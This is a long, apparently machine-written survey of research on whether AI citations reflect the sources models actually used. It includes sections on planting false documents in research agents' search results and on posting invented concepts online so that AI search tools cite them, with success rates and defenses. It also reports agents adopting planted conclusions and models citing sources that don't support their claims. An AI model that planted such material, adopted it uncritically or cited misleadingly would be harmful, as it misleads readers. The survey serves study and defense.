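|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited passage | Citation for the claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 |
| Passage from another question | Citation for the claim | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
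| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation for the claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 |

In the third row, the model cited the planted passage 84% of the time (79% to 90% across the four datasets). This rate is high because Khan and Bhuyan picked passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, so the rate without the planted words was 100%. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the planted words moved the citation in 11% to 20% of cases. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so the choice of passages doesn't explain their 55%.

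The difference in denominators explains only part of the gap between 57% and 14%. Without any planting, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If Khan and Bhuyan had counted only answers that repeated the words, their 14% would have been perhaps 19% to 23%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model or the rule of one citation per sentence.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets is unfaithful, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The test measures how easily a citation moves, so the model may well have used the Ledger passage in its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another explanation for the moves, which is that the altered passage contains the claim's words and a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand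 how often each explanation applies.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model, along with the Qwen model itself. They turned off the agents' searching so that all four models had the same five passages.

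| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed.

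This makes sense because the rewards depend on the answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search, so an agent loses no reward by citing the wrong passage. But the result might be different if the agents could search. They had learned to search over several turns in their own format, and here they had to answer at once from passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

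### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model had used its retrieved passages by altering them. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, which was no longer in the text, it had answered from memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number.

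When the passages gave a false date of 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote, correctly, that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of the passages even though they didn't support that date. When the passages gave 1967 for the first iPhone, the model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, but the model did use its source.

| Model | Claims from memory | Records where the model objected to the source |
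|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, perhaps because they know more, although the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Model family also mattered, since the Llama model relied on memory at almost twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters put citations on 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as on claims from the passages, so readers could tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation.

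These rates depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question gave away the number, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change to the date also mattered:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
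|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a date that is off by two centuries, so the test partly measures how implausible the edit is. The smallest edit reduces this problem the most.

The 14-billion-parameter model often flagged the planted dates as suspect. Asked when the last season of "Jersey Shore" aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It flagged the dates in 140 cases, and still did so in 43 when they were off by only 2 to 5 years. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages because they report the planted number. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

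The test also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory that ordinary citations don't have. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the altered text for 191 of them. This doesn't show which one it relied on when the two agreed, so the true share of ordinary claims that come from memory could be higher or lower than 8.2%.

### Support tests and origin

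Abbas and colleagues also tested whether classifiers that judge if a passage entails a claim could pick out the claims the models made from memory. They scored each classifier by how often it rated a random claim from memory as less supported than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Four classifiers, each tested on the output of all six models, averaged 0.53.

The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the support test. This is true of ordinary citations, and it is why no support test, however accurate, can establish that a model used its source. But it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so every claim from memory contradicted the text the classifier read. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its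 number in the passage it cited, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A good support test should have caught nearly all 35. The classifiers evidently missed the changed dates, and a stronger judge might do much better on the same altered text.

The model's own probabilities are somewhat more informative. Abbas and colleagues measured how the model's uncertainty at the disputed number changed when they removed the passages, and the average score rose to 0.79. But at most 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory, because it detects what the model knew rather than what it used. It also needs access to probabilities that companies don't provide for their leading models.

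### Matching names inside a model

Another approach is to examine the computation that produces the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. Parts of the model that changed this likelihood presumably help to decide whether it cites.

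In one example, the question asks for Uganda's capital, and the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The model's early layers appear to detect that "Uganda" occurs in both places. Later layers pass this signal on, making a citation more likely after the answer. Many components can disrupt the decision to cite, though none controls it alone. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers.

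The model's internal representation of the answer ("Kampala") wasn't among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a process running alongside answering determines whether the model cites, and that this process relies on shallow cues such as matching names. That would fit the planting results, in which a few matching words could lead the model to cite a source.

The experiment is less conclusive about the reliance on names. The irrelevant documents stated the same kind of fact about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to identify the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the separation between answering and citing is an inference. They studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

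### When source use matters to a reader

Someone who only wants to verify a claim needs a source that supports it. A page that says Berlin is the capital of Germany is good evidence for that claim whether or not the model learned the fact there. People also write from memory and look up a reference afterward, which is acceptable if the reference is sound. For this reader, a system can legitimately add citations after drafting. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with citing during writing and finds a trade-off between how many claims get citations and how many of the citations are correct. In both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval.

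A model's use of a source has little value if the source doesn't support the claim. A model can read a page closely, misunderstand it and write a false claim based on it.

But some readers treat the citation as the *reason* for the claim. Suppose a medical report cites a trial for a dosage, and the journal later retracts the trial. If the model took the dosage from the trial, the claim has lost its basis. If the model already knew the dosage and picked the trial because it agreed, the retraction is little evidence about whether the dosage is right, and the claim is based on something in the training data that nobody can inspect. Post-rationalization also biases the choice of evidence. An agent that starts with an answer and looks for a page that agrees may ignore pages that don't, and each of its citations will still pass a support test.

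Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where a reader may struggle to judge whether a long technical document supports a claim, and so has to trust that the system worked from the document. That is a good argument for measuring source use, but it would be unwise to rely on that measurement without also having an expert check that the document supports the claim. For most readers, support should come first, because a citation fails without it even if the model used the source.

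Sources can also influence an answer without appearing in it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model by removing one news article at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%), the model's written reasoning didn't change. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer for which seven uncited documents had more effect than one of the cited ones. This is a single example from a small model, and the method is designed to label about half the documents influential.

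### Agents that choose their own pages

Most of the tests above gave a model a few short passages and asked a factual question. A research agent chooses its own searches, reads many pages and often works from notes, so the model's memory can affect the report at more points. It might influence the choice of searches, fill a gap in the notes or supply a detail in the final draft. Changing a date in five passages tests only the last step. The value-changing test also covers only claims with numbers, and none of its models had more than 14 billion parameters. The rising rates in the Qwen family might continue in larger models, but those models might also detect the altered text more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

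There is evidence that large agents often start from what they already know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models answered up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a hard test of web search, without a search tool, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. More than half of the agents' search queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

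The same study then had six models search a collection with all the supporting documents removed. Their average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without searching. The study treats this as a failure because the agents abandoned correct answers they couldn't confirm, but the result also shows that the retrieved text affected what they wrote. If an agent thinks of an answer and keeps it only when a page confirms it, the page helps determine whether the claim appears in the report, even though the content came from memory. The three-part definition would probably count that as causal influence, but many readers would assume the agent had learned the fact from the page.

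In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely answer correctly without retrieving a document that contains the answer. They compared six agents on 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved such a document and others hadn't. Those that had were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, which makes it more likely to find the document, so this result can be consistent with the high scores without search. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate skill at searching from knowing what to search for.

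Memory matters much less for recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* also includes 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days, and every model answered fewer than 2% of these without searching. An agent that gets such a fact right almost certainly found it in the retrieved text, though it could still cite the wrong page.

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) shows that a controlled test on a large agent is feasible. Selvam and Ghosh saved complete search sessions by an agent using GPT-5.4, changed one thing in the retrieved text and had the model write the final answer again. When two pages supported the same fact, rewriting one with headings and lists gave it about 0.5 more citations per answer than rewriting it as plain prose, while the other page's count hardly changed. How often a page is cited therefore depends partly on how it presents its facts. Selvam and Ghosh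 don't claim that the citations show which page the model relied on.

The same setup could test source use by changing a fact in the saved pages. The test would need repeated runs, because 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed when Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical text.

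## What happens when the retrieved source is false or planted?

An agent that accurately summarizes and cites a false page will write a false report that still scores highly on citation support. In one experiment, research agents that could retrieve a single false document endorsed its conclusion in 54.7% of their reports on average. On the live web, AI search tools have cited a concept that researchers had invented less than a week earlier. An agent could resist such pages by relying less on retrieved text, but it would also ignore pages that correct its own mistakes.

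### Why support scores miss the problem

A support test checks whether the cited source backs a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, a report that cites the page and repeats the error passes, while a report that cites the page but gives the right year from memory fails.

Counting sources offers little protection, because pages copy one another. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that lacked independent origins, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict in the retrieved evidence. These answers were right, but a false story copied by three sites would look equally well corroborated.

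False sources occasionally include an admission that they are false. A researcher named Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease and wrote fake papers about it, one of which states, "This entire paper is made up", according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Chatbots presented the disease as real, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists cited the papers too. An answer that presents the disease as real is unfaithful to the paper containing that admission, but an agent that retrieved only the abstract might not have seen it.

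### Relying on the text helps and hurts

Following retrieved text improves answers when the text is good and worsens them when it isn't. In a 2025 study of health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, helpful documents raised the rate of correct answers above what models achieved without documents, and harmful ones lowered it. In *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without documents and 42.0% with misleading ones, despite instructions to be skeptical. Some methods that recovered correct answers from the model's memory also lowered accuracy when the document was right.

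No fixed level of trust in retrieved pages works everywhere. Suppose the retrieved page is right 95% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, independently, and that the two never make the same mistake. They conflict on 24% of questions, and the page is right in 79% of those conflicts (0.95 × 0.2 / 0.24), so the model should usually follow it. If pages are right only 70% of the time, the page is right in 32% of conflicts. These two situations can't be distinguished from the conflict alone. Someone who plants a page can also choose a subject on which the model has no information, so that its memory can't contradict the page.

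### One false document in a research agent's results

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often research agents adopt a false conclusion. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they had a model generate a specific false conclusion and documents supporting it. For a question about simulating catalysts, the documents described a nonexistent feature in a chemistry program that supposedly raised accuracy by at least 17.3% and had been adopted by 92% of research groups. The team checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records and confirmed that they were false.

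The researchers inserted the documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, rather than publishing them. Each agent ran on three language models. Reports counted as adopting the conclusion only if they endorsed it, so mentioning or refuting it didn't count. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

| False documents available | When they could appear | Reports adopting the conclusion |
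|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| One | Default setting | 54.7% |
| Up to three | Default setting | 61.0% |
| Up to five | Default setting | 58.3% |
| Up to three | First search | 40.5% |
| Up to three | Later searches | 44.2% |
| Up to three | After the last search, just before writing | 85.5% |

The 0% result shows that the documents caused the adoptions. It doesn't show that the agents were otherwise accurate, because the conclusions were too specific for even an inaccurate agent to reach by chance. The experiment also doesn't estimate how often agents encounter such documents in ordinary use.

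The 85.5% comes from runs with up to three documents, so it should be compared with 61.0% rather than 54.7%. Part of the remaining difference comes from exposure, since the late documents always reached the agent. In the default runs, agents retrieved at least one false document in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. They adopted the conclusion in about 67% of those tasks, so guaranteed exposure alone would not raise the rate to 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that continuing to research gives an agent the chance to challenge or displace a false document. The experiment also can't rule out that agents give more weight to whatever they read last.

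The documents' apparent source affected adoption more than their position in the search results. Adoption was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. Attributing them to a less prestigious publisher lowered adoption from 61.0% to 46.2%, and presenting them as social media posts instead of papers lowered it to 37.5%. Posts look less scholarly and contain less detail, so either difference could explain that drop.

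Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. When the three documents came from low-authority publishers, the rate was 8%. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they gave it the documents as files alongside its normal web search. An agent has some reason to trust a file from its user more than a page it finds online, so these rates aren't directly comparable to the others.

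The models could recognize these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, and they endorsed the documents' conclusions during longer tasks.

That suggests asking for the check explicitly. The team tested two defenses on DeerFlow. One instructed the system to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. The other used an agent to check and revise the finished report claim by claim.

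| Defense | Adoption across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Checking agent after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction with the checking agent worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the instruction alone gave 57%, the checking agent alone 58%, and the combination 62%. Zhu and colleagues point out that the checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could retrieve the false documents again and accept them. The adoption rate also doesn't show whether the defenses removed true claims.

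### Agents with true sources available

An invented software feature may have no page that refutes it, which makes the task harder. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents with plentiful true sources. They generated 15,476 articles on 77 fictional websites and wrote 587 questions answerable from the articles. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

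When a false article was added to the search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents could run up to 100 rounds of searching and reading, but GPT-5 averaged 6.61 calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, so the contradiction evidently didn't lead it to look further. The models' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though they answered only a small sample of questions from one of the test's four fictional worlds.

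Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents give too much weight to the top result, but they didn't test other positions. Position hardly mattered in Zhu and colleagues' results, which is evidence against that explanation. The models in *Synthetic Web* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more when sources disagree.

### Invented concepts on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted articles on public websites and questioned ten AI search tools every day for a week. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject already widely discussed. Each contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognize its material in an answer. Southern (2026), covering the paper in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-language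 tools had cited the invented concept and that other topics "mostly didn't land".

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The four English-language tools were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. The percentages in the table count only answers from the day a tool first cited the articles. Over the whole week, across all tools and topics, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated their details. A tool can also cite an article without repeating its details. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated their distinctive details.

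Southern's summary fits the product and the opinion, but the paper also describes a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including foods and places. Nine of them showed up to some degree in the tools' answers, and on average about five of the ten tools cited each topic. Planting false material can therefore work on more than one topic, at least when the subject is new. Liu, Hong and colleagues think existing coverage of a subject dilutes planted material, though their topics also differed in other ways. One tool was still citing the original articles four days after the researchers deleted them.

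A subject with few or no reliable pages is called a *data void*. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page for each of 56 such subjects and found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used, cited or listed the page in 31% of responses. Asking in a skeptical tone made little difference. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited a page warned the reader about it. This low rate of warnings is more worrying than the 31%, because an agent that finds one unfamiliar page can still answer honestly by telling the reader that.

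### Four policies for conflicting evidence

Retrieved text can conflict with what the model learned in training or with other retrieved text. Suppose a user asks when the Sichuan earthquake happened. The model learned 2008 in training, but the only relevant page it finds gives 2010.

| Policy | Answer | If the page is wrong | If the memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | "2010", citing the page | Grounded but false | Grounded and true |
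| Follow memory | "2008" | True but ungrounded | False and ungrounded |
| Report the conflict | "The page found gives 2010, but the model's own information is 2008" | The reader knows to check | The reader knows to check |
| Abstain | "The available evidence doesn't settle the year" | No false answer | A good source goes unused |

When two pages disagree, an agent can also look for a reason to prefer one, such as a later date or direct access to the records. An agent that explains its choice still reports the conflict, but if it silently picks a page, the reader sees a supported claim and no sign that the pages disagreed.

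Studies differ on whether models follow the text or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two such studies. Models kept to memory 47% of the time in one, which swapped names within existing passages, and followed the text 96% of the time in the other, which used fluently written alternatives. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. This fits the value-substitution test in the previous section, where models resisted implausible dates more often than plausible ones.

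Allowing a model to abstain doesn't reliably protect it from misleading sources. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers to questions with misleading passages when they could have declined. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the false name from the passage, and only 4.3% gave the right answer from memory. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that stricter instructions to stay faithful to the context reduced misled answers mainly by making the models abstain, and lowered their accuracy when the context was good.

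### EviScope: the same question with different evidence

Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tests whether a model changes its policy when the evidence changes. Each of 40 questions comes with four sets of documents:

- With a supporting passage, the model should answer and cite it.
- With the same passage among irrelevant ones, it should do the same.
- With the supporting passage removed, it should abstain.
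- With a contradicting passage added, it should say that the sources conflict.

A model passes a question only if it responds correctly to all four sets. Deswal tried a plain prompt that allowed all three responses, and another that told the model to first classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model and prompt | Abstained without support | Reported the conflict | Passed all four |
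|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, classify first | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 100% | 70% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classify first | 90% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify first | 100% | 95% | 87.5% |

Classifying first made both small models worse, in different ways. Qwen usually described missing evidence as conflicting evidence, which misinforms the reader about the sources but doesn't give a false answer. Llama answered 77.5% of the conflicting cases as if there were no conflict. The overall pass rate doesn't show this difference, and it is also lowered by ordinary reading errors. With the plain prompt, Qwen failed 20 of the 40 questions, but it had already failed 13 of those when the set contained the supporting evidence and no contradiction.

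Gemini's results are encouraging, but the conflicts were easy to detect because two short passages gave incompatible answers. The same model scored only 13.56% in *When Context Misleads: In-context Learning with Jurisdiction* (2026), which tests resistance to misleading material in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model there, gave answers consistent with reality in 49.57% of cases and with the misleading material in 40.43%. The tests differ in many ways, but detecting that two documents disagree may be much easier than rejecting a misleading document that nothing else in the prompt contradicts.

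EviScope also leaves out dates and source authority, so it always treats reporting the conflict as the right response. A model that answers "2008" when another passage gives 2010 fails, even though 2008 is correct. That is reasonable for a test of faithfulness, because the reader should know about the other passage, but a research agent would often have enough information to judge which passage is more credible.

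### What the report owes its reader

A faithful report should say who asserts a claim when the claim is important and rests on one source or an unfamiliar one. If a paper falsely reports that a new feature raises accuracy by 17.3%, repeating the figure as fact is false, but writing "One paper reports a 17.3% gain" is true and lets the reader see that the claim rests on one paper. Attributing every sentence would make a report tedious, and a reader may believe an attributed claim anyway, so the agent should still check what it cites.

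The report should also show disagreement that the agent found, since omitting it would distort the evidence. In a system with several agents, their notes must preserve the disagreement too. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) points out that separate agents must retrieve and report both claims before any model can compare them. The report doesn't need to give each side equal space, because doing so would reward anyone who plants a page that contradicts a well-established fact.

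Memory is most useful here as a reason to search again. If the agent remembers 2008 but finds a page that says 2010, it can look for another source on the earthquake. If it finds one that says 2008, the reader can check both pages. If it doesn't, the agent can say that 2008 comes from the model and has no retrieved source. Replacing the page's figure without saying so would hide the disagreement from the reader, even when the replacement is right.

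Evaluations need to assess the quality of sources separately from whether they support the answer's claims. A report about a propaganda campaign has to cite false pages, and a combined score would penalize it even if it described them accurately. A combined score could also give a respectable result to an answer that perfectly matches a worthless page. Zhao and colleagues' test separately assesses whether sources are independent, whether the answer attributes a disagreement to the right sources, and whether it weighs their authority and dates.

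Judging authority by appearance would make the problem worse, since agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment adopted false conclusions more often when the documents resembled papers from prestigious institutions. An agent should check things that are harder to fake, such as whether the institution exists and what the primary record contains. For the invented chemistry feature, the developer's own documentation would be better evidence than any number of favorable papers about it.

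## What makes reports more faithful, and at what cost?

An agent can choose its evidence before it writes, quote its sources as it writes, or check and repair a finished draft. Developers can also train the model to cite better. Each approach has raised support scores in controlled comparisons, though human readers have confirmed only some of the gains. The largest gains come from training, but researchers often score the trained model with the same classifier or rubric they used as the reward. Most of these methods also make reports less complete, take more computing time, or make the agent decline to answer more often.

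### Choosing the passages first

Most systems write a sentence and pick its citation in the same pass, so nothing forces the sentence to stay within the source. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order:

1. The model copies out the spans of the source documents that it wants to use. A program looks for each span in the documents and discards any it can't find.
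2. The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each planned sentence.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written.

The spans in a group then serve as the sentence's citation. Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with ALCE's, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes, using Google's Gemini for both. Human annotators judged a version of the new method that combines its last two steps.

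| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, citing while writing | 87.6% | 4.7 | 59 |
| Question answering, evidence first | 94.4% | 4.5 | 35 |
| Summarization, citing while writing | 89.3% | – | 47 |
| Summarization, evidence first | 79.9% | – | 22 |

The question-answering test was harder for the evidence-first method, because annotators had only about 48 tokens of cited text per sentence in which to find support, compared with 2,153 for the other method. The other method's 87.6% also seems to leave out uncited sentences. In the automatic evaluation, 26.9% of its sentences had no citation, compared with none for the evidence-first method. Counting those sentences as unsupported would have capped the other method's score at about 73%.

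The shorter evidence may also explain part of the loss in summarization. About 42% of the 109 sentences that annotators rejected had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the chosen span or in the sentence after it. The model's input still includes the text around the spans during the writing step, so it can add details from there. The method is also slower than writing in one pass because it calls the model several times.

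Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this without separate steps. The models list quotations and then write an answer based on them. This training improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's citation quality on ALCE's datasets by an average of 14.21%. The researchers filtered the training answers with one classifier, trained on human ratings, and scored the results with another, so the gain doesn't come from optimizing the model against the classifier that scored it.

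An agent can also plan its text around questions. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024), a program wrote questions that each retrieved passage answers. The model copied some of these into a plan, then wrote a summary answering them. With the plan, the share of cited sentences that the sources supported rose only from 72.6% to 74.4%. Both scores may be inflated, because the kind of classifier that measured support had also chosen the citations used to train the models with and without a plan. The method also has to generate questions for every passage, including those the summary never uses.

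These experiments gave the model a fixed set of documents. The closest test in a full research agent is the AI-Q trial described earlier, where replacing notes with original extracts produced a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

### What a quotation guarantees

A program can check that an agent didn't invent a quotation by searching for it in the source. The quotation may still not support the agent's claim, because the claim can include something the quotation doesn't.

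In an example from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation from the clinical guideline was genuine but gave only the dose and the purpose, so a clinician couldn't use it to verify when treatment should begin.

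For each of 222 clinical questions, researchers in one study gave 14 models the same guideline sections and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. A judge model then assessed whether the quotations supported each claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. If the support was partial, the judge searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the search |
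|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of Opus 5's claims were therefore grounded, but its quotations were too short or too few to show it. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more evidence, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Telling the models to quote support for every point of a claim helped most of them but didn't close the gap. The models had not been trained to score well with the judge, and the judge agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

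Some systems enforce exact quotation as the model writes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) requires a document identifier and a quotation after every claim. It tests three methods: using instructions alone, blocking any next word that would make the quotation differ from the document, and letting the model write freely before replacing quotations that nearly match with the closest real passage. Anthropic's Citations API also ties citations to exact passages. None of these methods checks that the passage supports the claim.

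Enforcement helped the models quote the right passage. On ASQA, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's quotations and the reference evidence was 12.8 out of 100 with instructions alone, 55.1 with blocking and 61.9 with replacement. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, and Gemma 3, the other model tested, scored lower on biomedical questions with enforcement than with instructions alone. These scores measure textual overlap, so they don't depend on a judge model.

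The drawback was frequent refusals. If a model failed to produce a valid citation after three retries, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. The retry rule may have contributed, because each attempt made the model's choice of words more random. Scores on biomedical yes-or-no questions also fell, from 81.8 with instructions alone to 69.5 with replacement and 63.9 with blocking. Yeginbergen and colleagues give this drop little weight because the unrestricted model often answered such questions without a citation. That is reasonable if every answer must have evidence, but users would still have lost some correct answers.

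### Checking and repairing a draft

Revising a draft can remove errors introduced at any stage. Fierro and colleagues describe an early version, best known from the RARR system, that retrieves evidence for a finished text and then edits the text to agree with it. A reviser can also change the citation or delete the claim.

Saxena and colleagues compared citing sources during writing with adding citations afterward. Seven of the eight methods they tested used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two annotators from a university library checked whether the evidence supported every claim in an answer. On average, 78% of answers passed when the system cited afterward and 69% when it cited during writing. Citations that were fabricated or outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of answers when the system cited afterward and 41% when it cited during writing.

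In the automatic evaluation, the most elaborate method of citing afterward found 75% of the reference citations on ALCE, compared with 37% for its counterpart. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored higher on correctness (94% against 75%) but found only 27% of the reference citations. The 94% and 27% figures don't fit the paper's definitions, because correctness combines precision with recall of the reference citations and couldn't exceed 43% with 27% recall.

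For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written. The evidence for this is limited because the methods compared differ in more than timing. On FEVER, for example, the methods that cite afterward attached a citation to a fixed claim, while those that cite during writing also had to write the claim. Adding a citation afterward also doesn't correct errors in the text. It is unclear which approach is faster. Saxena and colleagues found that the elaborate methods of citing during writing took longer, but *C²-Cite* (2026) counts the second pass needed to cite afterward as a disadvantage.

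Other tools look for a better source. *CiteGuard* (2025) is an agent that searches the scientific literature for the paper a passage should cite. It approaches human performance at finding the paper originally cited, and annotators judged the alternative papers it suggested relevant. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same task, with a reward of 1 for finding the original citation and 0 otherwise. But authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims, so a tool can succeed at this task and still recommend a bad source. CiteGuard also can't find papers missing from Semantic Scholar, the database it searches.

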